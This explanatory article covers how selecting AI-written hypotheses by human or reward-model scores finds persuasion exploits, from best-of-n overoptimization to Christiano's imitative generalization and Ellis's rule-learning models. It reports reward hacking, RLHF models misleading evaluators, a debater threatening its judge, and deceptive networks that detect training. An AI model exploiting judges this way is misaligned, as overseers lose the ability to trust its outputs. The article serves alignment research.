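# Optimizing human-readable hypotheses against human judges, and the persuasion exploits that result

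## Why choosing the most convincing explanation can go wrong

AI developers increasingly ask people to check work that those people could not easily have produced, such as a forecast based on more records than anyone can read. In one family of proposals, the AI system gives its reasons in ordinary language and people judge which reasons are sound. The system writes many general hypotheses about a body of data, or many explanations for a single answer. A person, or a model trained to imitate a person, scores them, and those with high scores are kept. One such proposal, imitative generalization, looks for the written hypothesis that best combines plausibility to humans with fit to known data.

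Human-readable hypotheses are appealing because people can inspect them, whereas they cannot read off what a neural network has learned from its millions of weights. But people find some texts convincing for reasons that have little to do with truth, and a procedure that writes thousands of texts and keeps the most convincing one is well suited to finding such texts.

### Hypotheses, priors and likelihoods

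A hypothesis is a claim about the world that leads one to expect some observations more than others. In *A tutorial introduction to Bayesian models of cognitive development*, Perfors, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2011) consider a friend, Sally, who is coughing. For simplicity, they assume that the only possible causes are a cold, heartburn and lung cancer. The prior is how strongly one believes each hypothesis before hearing the cough, which they set at 0.5 for a cold, 0.4 for heartburn and 0.1 for cancer. The likelihood is the probability of a cough if the hypothesis were true, which they set at 0.8 for a cold, 0.1 for heartburn and 0.9 for cancer.

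Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.40 for the cold, 0.04 for heartburn and 0.09 for cancer. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.53, gives the posterior, which is how strongly one should believe each explanation after hearing the cough. The posterior is about 0.75 for the cold. It is only 0.17 for cancer, even though cancer explains the cough slightly better than a cold does, because cancer was improbable to begin with.

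Suppose we add a dinner guest to the example, a gifted storyteller who describes a cousin whose cough turned out to be a tumour. The listener's prior for cancer climbs to 0.5, leaving 0.3 for a cold and 0.2 for heartburn. Sally's cough and the likelihoods are unchanged, but the posterior for cancer is now 0.63. If the guest had instead mentioned that Sally had smoked two packs a day for forty years, a higher prior would have been justified, as Perfors and colleagues note. Either remark would raise the listener's prior, but only the one about smoking is relevant to Sally's lungs. In the AI proposals, the hypothesis is a whole text, often labeled Z, and the prior is a person's sense of how plausible that text is, so irrelevant stories in the text can raise the prior too.

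### Judges, proxy judges and RLHF

The judge is the person, or the model standing in for a person, whose score decides which text is kept. Human judging is slow and expensive, so developers usually collect a sample of human judgments, train a model to predict them, and use that model's scores from then on. This proxy judge is more commonly called a reward model. To check whether a judge was right, experimenters need questions whose correct answers, called gold labels, they know and the judge does not. They also use gold labels to calculate the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that the judge accepts as correct.

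In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, receives a numerical reward for it, and is trained to make high-reward outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second model, called the reward model, which acts as a proxy for human judges. People compare two responses to the same prompt, the reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model is then trained against the reward model's scores. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) adds that developers can repeat the cycle, collecting new comparisons of the updated model's outputs to refine the reward model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this method as the core from which today's wider set of "post-training" methods grew.

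In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) test whether RLHF makes models better at misleading their evaluators. They distinguish between whether an output is correct, how a person short of time rates it, and what score the proxy gives it. They argue that text that exploits only the proxy does limited harm, because a person who reads it can still reject it. A weakness that the proxy has learned from human ratings is worse, because text that exploits it may also get past the human reader.

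### Errors that selection finds

Judges make mistakes even on ordinary material. For example, a tired reader might miss a sign error that the calculation's author also missed. Experimenters can estimate the rate of such honest errors by checking a random sample of judgments against gold labels.

If a procedure writes a thousand explanations and keeps the one with the highest score, the reader sees the explanation the judge rated most generously. The error rate measured on a random sample of explanations no longer applies to it. Selecting by score is enough to cause this, even if nobody intends to deceive the reader.

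A persuasion exploit is a feature of a text that raises the judge's score without making the conclusion more likely to be true. Scott Alexander (2017), in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, called logical debate an asymmetric weapon, one that is stronger in the hands of people who are right, and contrasted it with narrative, rhetoric and violence, which work for anybody. For example, a health institute can make an engaging documentary about a smoker who got lung cancer, but a tobacco company can make an equally engaging one about a man whose cancer came from asbestos. For explanations written by AI systems, it is useful to define the distinction by frequency. A technique is asymmetric if it appears more often in support of true conclusions than false ones, and symmetric otherwise.

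By that definition, a technique can count as an exploit in one setting and not in another. Citations in a legal memo are presumably a decent sign of care when lawyers write the memos and colleagues look up the cases. *Better Call Reward* (2026) follows a legal reasoning model through reinforcement learning, during which its answers gained citations, legal jargon and about 86 words in length. On 320 held-out examples, the model got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and improved on only 4. The paper's subtitle attributes the reward hacking (raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure) to "strategic abstention", so the changes in style may not have caused the losses. Still, a reader who took the citations as a sign of accuracy would have trusted the model more as it got worse.

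This problem is generally known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. In its usual form, the law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people treat it as a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows how a mild form of the law differs from a severe one. Suppose a judge's score is true quality plus random noise, and both are normally distributed with the same spread. A text that scores two points above average is then, on average, only one point better than average. In this mild form, the score overstates the text's quality, but higher-scoring texts are still better on average, so more selection still helps. In the severe form, more selection makes the chosen texts worse, which happens only if the errors are concentrated among the highest scores.

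### The best of n: an invented example

The simplest selection method is best-of-n, which draws n candidates at random and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of candidate explanations are correct and the judge scores them 7. Another 0.1% are wrong but persuasive and score 9. The remaining 89.9% are wrong and score 4.

A correct explanation wins when the draw contains no 9 and at least one 7. Each candidate has a 0.999 chance of not being a 9, so the chance that none of the n is a 9 is 0.999ⁿ. That figure includes the draws in which every candidate scores 4, which have probability 0.899ⁿ, and those have to come off:

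Chance that the winner is correct = 0.999ⁿ − 0.899ⁿ

| Candidates drawn (n) | Chance that the winner is correct | Average score of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 4.3 |
| 10 | 65% | 6.0 |
| 50 | 95% | 7.1 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 8.3 |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 9.0 |

Moderate search helps a great deal, but heavy search ruins the result. Results peak at around 44 candidates. By then the draw almost always contains a correct explanation, so further candidates add little except more chances of turning up a 9. The right-hand column still improves steadily all the way down, so it doesn't show this decline.

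This judge is very accurate by ordinary standards. Given one correct explanation and one wrong one picked at random, it prefers the correct one 99.9% of the time. An auditor who checked a hundred random wrong explanations would have about a one in ten chance of finding a persuasive one.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the general formula for this example. As n grows, the chance of success approaches the share of correct candidates within the top band of scores, whatever the average accuracy across all candidates. Here that share is zero, but if half the 9s were correct, the chance of success would approach 50%.

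The same work covers a gentler rule, where one sets a pass mark and chooses at random among the candidates that reach it. With a pass mark of 7, 10.1% of candidates pass, and 10.0% both pass and are correct. The chance of choosing a correct explanation therefore rises to 99% and stays there as more candidates are drawn. In this example, the damage comes from always choosing the highest-scoring candidate. The pass mark works only while persuasive errors stay rare among the explanations that pass.

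 Reinforcement learning erodes that rarity, because it changes the model that writes the candidates, and whatever passes becomes more common with each round.

### The same curve with real judges

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) reported an early case of this effect in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They trained a model, the verifier, to estimate whether a solution to a grade-school math problem was correct. They then generated many solutions to each problem and submitted the one the verifier ranked highest. Accuracy rose as they increased the number of solutions to 400 per problem, then began to fall. They suggest that the larger searches were finding solutions that fooled the verifier.

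Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall systematically. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so a large reward model played the part of the humans and its scores counted as the truth. They trained smaller proxy judges on its comparisons, then optimized text against the proxies, both by reinforcement learning and by taking the best of up to 60,000 candidates. The true score first rose and later fell. For best-of-n it followed the curve

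R = d(α − βd)

where R is the gain in true score and d measures how far selection has moved the output from the model's original behavior. (Formally, d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions; for best-of-n that divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of n.) The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The true score peaks at d = α/2β and declines from there. Larger proxies and more training data gave better results. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, found similar declines across a wide range of simulated environments, so the pattern does not depend on language.

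The more comparisons a proxy is trained on, the more candidates it can usefully search over. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and searched over up to 8,192 responses per prompt. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their theory implies that the number of candidates can grow at most roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons, with ever smaller improvements in quality.

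Both studies treat another model's score as the "truth", so they measure only how far a proxy's scores diverge from those of its teacher, the model it learned from. They would miss a bias toward persuasive writing that both models share. If the teacher overrated confident prose, the proxy would learn to do the same, and the "true" score would rise as the prose grew more confident.

Adding judges helps less when the judges share weaknesses. Iyengar found that a third of 11,015 wrong answers to competition mathematics problems got past at least six of eight language-model judges. Nobody had optimized those answers against the judges, so a search would start with many errors that already get past most of them. Extra judging did help on a set of difficult science questions. With 64 candidates, using the majority of nine verdicts, each from a judge picked at random from the eight, raised the success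 rate by 4.8 percentage points compared with using a single verdict.

How much search is safe depends heavily on the kind of check. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had models write programs until one passed a limited set of tests. When they penalized wrong programs that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with no penalty for compute, because the hard problems that need many attempts are also the ones on which wrong programs pass the tests. A proof checker accepts no wrong proofs, so there is no limit to how long one can safely search against it.

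When a judge's score selects a text, it is therefore worth asking what else constrains the text and how strongly it was optimized. A formal proof must be valid and a hypothesis about data must fit the data, but an essay on a matter nobody can verify only has to satisfy its reader. Picking the better of two drafts does very little to exploit the judge's weaknesses, while a long run of reinforcement learning against a fixed proxy can exploit them heavily.

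## Learning the prior and imitative generalization

*Learning the prior* (Paul Christiano, 2020) starts with a forecasting problem. Somebody has a large collection of past questions with known answers, D, and wants answers to a collection of new questions, D*. For example, D might hold forecasts from the last few years, and D* questions about the years ahead. The usual approach is to train a neural network until it predicts the answers in D, then run it on D*.

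Many networks would fit D about equally well. Which one the developers get depends on technical details, such as which network the training algorithm reaches most easily. These details amount to a prior, which Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, called "somewhat strange" because it has little in common with what a sensible person would conclude from the same data. This hardly matters if D* closely resembles D, but otherwise the known answers no longer separate the good networks from the bad ones, and the prior determines which kind the developers get.

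The worst case involves questions whose answers people cannot check. A network can score well on checkable questions either by finding and reporting the true answer or by predicting which answer the graders will accept. *Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022), a critical review of the idea, recounts Christiano's fear that training would favor the second policy, which may be simpler because it involves only things that people can verify.

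Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) state the problem most clearly in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault by carrying out plans too complicated for people to follow. People judge each plan by a predicted video of its results. Some plans would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. But the network that predicts the video must somehow account for the swap or tampering to predict correctly. So the developers train an add-on, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?", using simple cases where people are sure of the answer.

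Two different reporters would pass this training. A "direct translator" translates the network's internal model of events into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, and the developers have no reliable labels for those cases. If a labeler makes a mistake during training, the human simulator scores better than the direct translator because it reproduces the mistake.

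### The procedure

Christiano's remedy is to replace the network's prior with a human one. If D were small, a person could read it, learn from it and make the forecasts. If D were small but D* were huge, people could forecast a random sample of D* and a network could learn to imitate them on the rest. For the hard case, where D has perhaps billions of examples and nobody can read it all, Christiano proposes condensing D into a text, Z, that people can read instead. Z might be a few pages of background: some models for extrapolating trends, some important assumptions, and estimates of many quantities.

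The procedure then runs as follows.

1. People judge how plausible various candidate texts are on their face. A network learns to imitate these judgments and so supplies Prior(Z).
2. People take a candidate text as true and judge how probable an answer y is for a question x. This is P(y|x, Z), and a second network, f, learns to imitate it.
3. A search looks for the text with the highest total of

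log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y|x, Z)

where the sum runs over every question and known answer in D.

4. People read the winning text, Z*, and use it to answer a random sample of the questions in D*.
5. Another network learns to imitate those answers and handles the rest of D*.

The formula is the calculation from the coughing example, except that it adds the logarithms of the prior and likelihood instead of multiplying the probabilities. It leaves out the final division, which would be the same for every text and so wouldn't change their order. Probabilities are below 1, so their logarithms are negative, and totals closer to zero are better. The formula also assumes that, once a reader has accepted Z, the answer to one question has no bearing on the next. People therefore only have to judge one example at a time, and the computer adds up billions of these judgments.

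Few people could state the log probability of a page of text, so Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, suggests asking people which of two texts, or two answers, is more likely. The networks are then trained on these comparisons, much like the reward models of RLHF, and serve as proxy judges in the same sense. As the search moves on to new texts, people compare those too, and the networks are retrained.

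A commenter, Charlie Steiner, asked what would stop f from learning facts about the data on its own, making Z irrelevant. Christiano replied that f is trained only to predict what a person would say when given Z, not to match the known answers in D. A useful fact can therefore improve the total only if it is in Z, where people can read it.

It is somewhat unclear what kind of thing Z is. Christiano says it should express uncertainty, for instance by stating that each infected person passes a disease on to between two and three others. But the formula picks out a single best text, and *Notes on Learning the Prior* concludes that the published descriptions are hard to read any other way.

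### Huskies on snow

Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano at OpenAI, named it imitative generalization and illustrated it with the task of labeling dog breeds in photographs. The labelers are familiar with dogs but don't know the names of breeds, and no guidebook exists. They have a set of labeled photographs, D, in which every husky happens to stand on snow. In the unlabeled set, D*, some huskies stand on grass.

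A network trained on D might learn that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, or that a husky is a picture with many white pixels in its lower half. Both rules fit D, and nothing in the design of a neural network favors the first. People favor it, even if they have never heard of huskies, because they expect a breed's name to depend on the animal and not on the ground under it.

In imitative generalization, Z is a guidebook for labeling the photographs. The search looks for a guidebook that people find sensible and that leads them to the right labels on D. People then use the chosen guidebook to label a sample of D*, including some huskies on grass, and the final network learns from those labels.

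Each network is used only on the kinds of photographs it was trained on. The network f learns from human judgments about the photographs in D and is used to score guidebooks on D. The final network learns from photographs drawn at random from D* and then labels others from the same collection. People with the guidebook make the risky generalization from snow to grass. When a commenter suggested that the strange prior would come back in the final network, Christiano answered that one can collect as many labeled samples from D* as one likes, and that networks do well under those conditions. Developers can also ask people to check any doubtful photograph.

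All this assumes that the networks can imitate people closely. Barnes also concedes that the dog example is artificial, since in practice one would just buy the labelers a book about dogs. The scheme is meant for subjects that no existing book explains and where the pattern is too complicated for people to learn from a few examples.

### A persuasive guidebook

Suppose, with invented numbers, that D contains 100 images and that there are three candidate guidebooks, which differ only in what they say about huskies.

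| Guidebook | Log prior | Log likelihood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape rule | −20 | −10 | −30 |
| Snow rule, stated plainly | −35 | −5 | −40 |
| Snow rule, in reassuring words | −19 | −5 | −24 |

With natural logarithms, a log likelihood of −10 over 100 images means that readers typically give the correct label a probability of about 90%, and −5 means about 95%. The snow rule does slightly better because white ground is easier to recognize than a wolfish look. But people find the plain snow rule about three million times less plausible than the shape rule, so the shape rule scores 10 points higher overall, as Barnes hopes.

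The third guidebook contains the same snow rule in friendlier language. It might say that any experienced breeder knows a working dog by the country it works in, so a careful observer looks at the setting first. The extra words are a persuasion exploit, since they leave the labels and the likelihood unchanged but raise the prior by 16 points, which makes this guidebook win.

Sixteen points correspond to a factor of nearly nine million. Small effects of phrasing can add up to that much in a long text. If a guidebook had 40 entries and smooth writing made each one seem 1.5 times as plausible, the log prior would rise by 40 × log 1.5, or just over 16.

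More data can undo this if the true rule fits the data better. Suppose D also included a photograph of a husky on grass. Readers who believe the snow rule might give "husky" a probability of 1%, so that rule loses 4.6 points, while readers who believe the shape rule still give it 90%, so theirs loses 0.1. The reassuring guidebook's lead falls from 6 points to 1.5, and another such photograph puts the shape rule ahead. Because the prior is counted only once while every example adds to the evidence, a true rule that gains g points per example on average makes up a deficit of B points after roughly B/g examples.

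This remedy is unavailable if every husky in D is on snow. When both rules fit equally well, each new photograph changes both totals by the same amount, so the prior decides between them however large D becomes. With the numbers in the table, more photographs of the same sort make things worse, because the snow rule gains 0.05 points on the shape rule with each one. After 300 images, even the plain version of the snow rule, without persuasive writing, has caught up.

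So the human prior has the most influence when the rules agree on D and disagree on D*. The scheme exists for these cases, but in them the data can't reveal whether human judges gave a text a high prior only because it was persuasive.

A guidebook can also influence the reader's likelihood judgments. Suppose it adds that breeders have tried these rules on thousands of dogs and never known one to fail. Readers who believed this might give their labels a probability of 98% instead of 95%. On D, where the snow rule works, that adds about 0.03 points per image. The gain grows with the size of D, from 3 points over 100 images to 30 over 1,000, which is nearly twice what the reassuring wording added to the prior. On D*, the same claim makes readers more confident in the wrong label for a husky on grass.

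A cruder version depends on how the developers ask the question. If people see only the recorded answer and rate how plausible it is, a text that makes them more agreeable will score higher on every example. Requiring readers to divide 100% among all the possible labels would prevent this, because they could only raise one label's share by lowering another's.

Despite these weaknesses, the requirement to fit D rules out much writing that is merely pleasant. Explanation-based reward, in which a judge scores the explanation attached to an answer, doesn't have to include such a test.

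### The human judge as an oracle

Christiano acknowledged early on that he had set the judge's faults aside. He wrote that one can study the difficulties of the search by treating the human as "an oracle for a reasonable prior", and he expected to relax this assumption later, as in other work on learning from people. That is a fair way to divide up a research problem, but the assumption hides persuasion exploits, because an oracle would have given both versions of the snow rule the same prior.

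Christiano also conceded, in reply to a reader, that an image classifier built by his method would still have adversarial examples, which are pictures altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the classifier's answer. He explained that the method only distills the overseer's judgments into a network, and that existing image classifiers are already distillations of that kind.

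The question concerned photographs, but the networks that score Z are distilled from human judgments in the same way. They are more exposed than an image classifier because the search looks for whichever guidebook they score highest, whereas a photograph of a dog normally reaches a classifier by chance.

Barnes suggests collecting new human judgments as the search proceeds. This should help against text that fools only the networks, because people would read the top-scoring hypothesis, find it absurd and mark it down. It wouldn't help against the reassuring snow rule, which people themselves rated highly. Wen and colleagues identified this more serious kind of weakness in RLHF, where the proxy has learned a human error.

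Persuasive text might also get people to abandon their instructions. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Barnes said that the experiments and theory up to then had basically assumed that human judges do as they are told. Barnes and a fellow researcher, Evan Hubinger, had discussed an example they considered silly, in which an AI debater drops the subject and tells the judge that they will suffer horribly unless they pick its answer. Barnes was talking about debate, but expected the same issue to come up for many other methods of aligning AI.

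Christiano hoped that AI assistance would help people do better than they could alone, and would also let Z grow from a few pages to a whole library. Judging the prior of a text too large for anyone to read raises separate problems, which belong in the discussion of debate.

### Finding the text

Even with a perfect judge, developers still need a way to find Z. They train neural networks by calculating which small change to each weight would improve the result, then making all those changes at once. They can't do this with a text, because words can't be adjusted by small amounts. Christiano and Barnes both suggest having people write hypotheses, or propose edits to the current one, so that a network can learn to imitate how people explore. The search would then cover the kinds of texts that a person might come up with.

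Finding Z also must not take far more computing power than training a network on D directly, or developers will be tempted to skip it. In 2020, Christiano thought the search looked harder than ordinary training, but he was fairly optimistic that researchers could solve the engineering problems.

A deeper obstacle is that some knowledge is hard to put into words. People learn to tell dog breeds apart much faster from examples than from descriptions, and dogs are an easy case because people are very good at vision. Barnes doubts that anyone could write usable instructions for how proteins fold. In a later interview with Daniel Filan on AXRP, Christiano compared Z to a reference manual that people trust while they work, and said that the plan is "completely screwed" if the manual has to be text. For example, a vision network may have learned that a certain kind of curve often belongs to a book.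 People can put that into words, but the description is far longer than the network's own representation and harder to search over.

Barnes points out that Z could also be a very short text telling people to copy the output of a big neural network. People who followed this instruction would get nearly every answer in D right, but on D* they would be relying on the network's strange prior again. Only a low human prior could rule out this Z, and it would have to be extremely low. Suppose the network gives the right label 99% probability on average, and readers of the shape rule give it 90%. Over 10,000 images, the network's log likelihood is higher by about 953. To cancel that, people would have to find "trust this network" less plausible than the shape rule by a factor of about 10^414.

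Penalizing the black box therefore won't be enough. A readable hypothesis also has to fit the data about as well as the black box does, so that the human prior is needed only to break the tie.

### From text to annotated networks

Barnes's candidate for such a hypothesis is a neural network with written notes on its parts. For example, neuron 327 might be annotated as responding to dog ears, and the last neuron as indicating a husky. The search would adjust the weights and notes together to find a combination that people consider plausible and that helps them label D. The network can do the work that is hard to put into words, while people examine how its parts fit together. Barnes compares this to a blind person labeling photographs. With written instructions, that person would have to go through the image pixel by pixel, but working detectors for floppy ears, tails and fluffy coats would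 make the job manageable.

The notes are still text and can mislead. A part of the network that detects snow would do just as well on D if its note read "husky detector". Barnes relies on the human prior to catch this. A person who saw a snow detector triggering the husky detector, with no contribution from ears or fur, should find the arrangement suspicious. But the search could also rename the snow detector "pale winter coat", which would make the arrangement look natural. If "pale winter coat" led people to the right labels on D, only a closer look at the network would reveal that the note was wrong.

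Christiano later came to a similar view of Z. He had at first imagined it as a text much larger than any network, which another network would produce piece by piece on request. About a year after the original post, he wrote that Z would have to reflect the structure of the unaligned network, the one developers would have trained on D without these precautions. He also wondered whether the proposal in some sense only restated the original problem. *Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving as reaching much the same conclusion about Z, that it will probably end up being the weights.

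This makes the idea similar to Microscope AI, a proposal by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. Developers would train a network, examine what it has learned, and let people use that knowledge in their own work, without ever deploying the network itself. In Barnes's comparison, Microscope AI extracts a human-readable object from a finished network, while imitative generalization searches for such an object directly. Both approaches work only if such an object exists. A little encouraging evidence comes from OpenAI Microscope, a collection of images showing what the neurons in several vision networks respond to. Browsing the images taught the team that built the collection a lot about how to tell dog breeds apart.

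*Notes on Learning the Prior* asks, without settling the question, whether imitative generalization then amounts to Microscope AI, in which case researchers might do better to work on interpretability directly. The two would still differ in how researchers check an interpretation. Imitative generalization judges notes partly by whether people who rely on them get the right answers on D. Notes that called the ear detectors boat detectors would fail that test, even if they read well.

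### When the best hypothesis has no diamond in it

Christiano and colleagues returned to imitative generalization in their work on the vault. They propose a way to train an honest reporter, look for any situation in which it would fail, and then try to repair it. One proposal was to have AI assistants help people do science until they understood everything that the network's predictions draw on. This fails if training a network is a more efficient way to acquire some kinds of knowledge than doing science. Their repair was imitative generalization, which would search directly for the best model of the vault and give it to people instead of waiting for them to discover it.

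"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a case in which the repair fails even if the technical difficulties are solved. The search was supposed to add new knowledge, about transistors for instance, and leave familiar ideas such as "diamond" and "robber" in place. But the model that predicts best might not use these ideas at all, and might track the positions of atoms instead. People who adopted it could predict every frame of the video and still be unable to say whether the diamond was in the room. The report calls this an ontology mismatch, an ontology being the set of things a model uses to describe the world.

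People would then need a translation from atoms to diamonds, and a human simulator could again supply one that passes every check they can make. Christiano and colleagues think the right translation might be obvious to people once they saw it. They weren't satisfied with that, because they wanted to explain how people would recognize it.

This counterexample shows that a Z can pass both tests in the formula and still leave people unable to answer the questions they care about, even without persuasive writing or any mistake in the human prior. It comes from the worst case, and a real search might well keep the diamond.

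### Failures too rare to see in training

Inner alignment is the question of whether a trained network is pursuing what its training rewarded or only behaves as if it were. Imitative generalization leaves this question largely open. In the discussion of *Learning the prior*, Daniel Kokotajlo imagined a network that trains on N human answers and then answers 10N more questions from the same collection, with nothing to distinguish training from use. If it gives a catastrophic answer with probability 1/(10N) each time, it has about a 90% chance of getting through training without one and about a 63% chance of giving at least one in use.

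Christiano agreed that random samples from D* guarantee good behavior only on average, and that developers would need something else to deal with failures too rare to appear in training. He argued that without imitative generalization, developers couldn't get even good average behavior, because nobody could tell whether a given answer was good or bad. Once people can tell, developers can search for the rare failures. Hubinger sided with Kokotajlo, noting that training on a finite number of samples can still produce a deceptive network that sometimes misbehaves.

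In practice, a network may also find clues about whether it is in training. Questions change over time, and *Notes on Learning the Prior* mentions that a network might learn to keep track of the date, or to recognize when nobody can modify it any more. Christiano told Filan that he hoped a reference manual would be smaller than a scheming AI system containing the same knowledge, so that training would find the manual first. He thought it fairly likely that developers would also need adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that cause bad behavior and training the network on them.

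As of 2022, nobody appears to have run the full scheme. Christiano wrote that his original post was nowhere near a convincing argument that it could be done. Barnes described it as more of a research proposal than an algorithm, and told AXRP that they had nothing that seemed likely to work, though it felt like the right direction. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, which works through the mathematics in detail, still treats the nature of Z as an open question. However, researchers have built much smaller systems that search over hypotheses written in ordinary language.

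## Two working searches over written hypotheses: number concepts and system prompts

In the Number Game, an experiment from cognitive psychology, people see a few numbers between 1 and 100 that follow a hidden rule and rate how likely other numbers are to follow it. The number 16 alone could suggest square numbers, powers of two, even numbers or numbers ending in 6. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, people are almost certain that the other powers of two follow the rule, but they still give even numbers such as 24 some chance. In *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, Ellis (2023) built a computer model of this behavior that searches over rules written in English.

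The model has the main parts of imitative generalization on a very small scale. The written rule corresponds to Z, the example numbers are the data, and people's judgments shape the prior. However, nobody in Ellis's work rates a rule.

### Guessing the rule behind 16, 8, 2 and 64

A language model called Codex reads the example numbers and completes the sentence "The number is", typically 50 to 100 times. Codex then translates each completed sentence into a short Python program, and running the program on every number from 1 to 100 shows which of them the rule covers. The likelihood assumes that someone picked the examples at random from the numbers covered. If a rule C covers |C| numbers, the probability of seeing a particular one of them, X, is

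p(X|C) = (1 − ε)/|C| + ε/100

where ε is a small allowance for examples that break the rule. For a number outside the rule, only the last term remains.

A rule that covers fewer numbers gives each of them a higher probability. There are 50 even numbers up to 100 but only seven powers of two, counting 1, so ignoring ε, the four examples are (50/7)⁴, or about 2,600, times as likely under "powers of two" as under "even numbers". But a rule can be too narrow. "The number is 2, 8, 16 or 64" covers just four numbers, so the examples are (7/4)⁴, or about 9, times as likely under it as under "powers of two", and only the prior can rule it out.

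Ellis compares two priors. The "pretrained" prior is the probability that a small language model assigns to the wording of the rule. For the "tuned" prior, another network converts the wording into 384 numbers that roughly summarize its meaning, and the log prior is a weighted sum of these. Ellis adjusted the weights until the whole model's predictions came as close as possible to the average human ratings of the test numbers.

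The model predicts whether a new number belongs by adding up the posterior probabilities of all the proposed rules that cover it. The formula for imitative generalization instead requires choosing one best text.

With 50 to 100 proposals, the pretrained prior fitted the human ratings fairly well and the tuned prior fitted them very closely. Ellis measured the fit on ratings held out of the tuning, because a model with about 400 adjustable parameters, nearly all of them weights in the prior, could easily overfit ratings from only eight people. Writing the hypotheses in Python instead of English made the fit clearly worse, even with a tuned prior, and so did proposing rules without looking at the examples.

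### Rules about shapes

Ellis's second test used data from an earlier experiment in which 1,596 people tried to learn 112 concepts. Participants saw a batch of up to five shapes, which varied in size, color and form, and picked out the ones they thought an alien would call "wudsy". They then saw the right answers and moved on to the next batch. Some concepts were as simple as "green triangles", but others depended on comparisons, such as being the largest object in the batch.

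Here GPT-4 proposed the rules, 100 for each batch. Ellis's model explained 81% of the variance in people's responses on held-out learning curves, far more than GPT-4 did on its own, and came within 3% of human accuracy. It also fit people's responses somewhat better than a conventional program-learning system that had made about a billion proposals over logical formulas. That system's formulas could not express two new concepts, shapes of the most common color and shapes of the least common color, but Ellis's model learned both.

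Tuning the prior was critical in this test. There are many ways to phrase a complicated rule, and the pretrained prior was very sensitive to the phrasing, whereas the tuned prior could learn to focus on the meaning. The untuned prior therefore had a weakness like the one that let the snow rule win when it was worded reassuringly.

A prior that matches people also reproduces their mistakes. In one case the correct concept was roughly "the largest object, if it is also blue", but both the participants and the model seem to have learned "the largest blue object". When Ellis tuned the model for accuracy instead, it did slightly better than people at the task but predicted their answers less well. Ellis could measure the gap between matching people and being accurate because the shapes had gold labels, but nobody has such labels for the questions that imitative generalization is meant to answer.

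### Judging examples instead of rules

In Ellis's system, people judge numbers and shapes, and the system fits its prior over sentences to those judgments. Ellis valued this because it avoids collecting written rules from people. It also leaves persuasive writing very little chance to sway the judgments, since the people making them never read the sentences.

The likelihood is similarly protected. Adding a sentence that claims experts have tested the rule on thousands of numbers, like the breeders' claim in the dog guidebook, would not change the likelihood as long as the translator ignored the sentence and produced the same Python program.

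The tuned prior is probably easier to exploit. It is a weighted sum of text features fitted to a modest amount of data, so an extensive search could presumably find strange sentences that it rates highly. But Codex and GPT-4 wrote their proposals to fit the examples and were not trained against the prior, and a hundred proposals is a small search.

These safeguards work only for subjects where people can judge the examples and a program can test the rule. Ellis restricted the work to abstract concepts such as "prime numbers less than 30" and left out ones that depend on perception, such as "dog", so the method would not apply to the huskies.

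A follow-up from Ellis's group, *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026), keeps the code but replaces the tuned prior with a preference for short English descriptions. A language model revises a small pool of hypotheses as each example arrives. In tests on 250 rules for transforming lists of numbers, the system made five proposals at a time and predicted which rules people would find hard far better than an earlier system that searched through 500,000 programs.

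It also reproduced people's tendency to cling to early guesses. People who first see 30, 31 and 33 tend to settle on "numbers around 30", and later examples such as 24, 21, 36 and 39 don't fully change their minds. If 31 comes near the end instead, people settle on multiples of three and disregard the 31. In a game where players build arrangements of shapes to discover a hidden rule, giving the model more computing power eventually made it less like a person. Searching harder can therefore make it a worse model of human learning, which is a reason not to treat agreement with people as a measure of truth.

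In one experiment by Piriyakulkij and colleagues, a shopping assistant asked questions to work out which product a customer wanted. No Python program could generally decide whether an answer like "something gentle for dry hair" fitted a particular shampoo, so they used a language model's judgment as the likelihood. The products came from a fixed list, and nobody was optimizing their descriptions. In a search that could rewrite the hypotheses, relying on a model's judgment here would create a new opening for persuasion exploits.

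### Scientist AI and learned probabilities

Yoshua Bengio has proposed a much larger system of the same general kind. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes Scientist AI, which would explain the world and answer questions about it without pursuing goals of its own. Its world model would generate theories stated in ordinary or formal language. Its inference machine would answer questions by averaging the theories' predictions, weighted by each theory's posterior probability.

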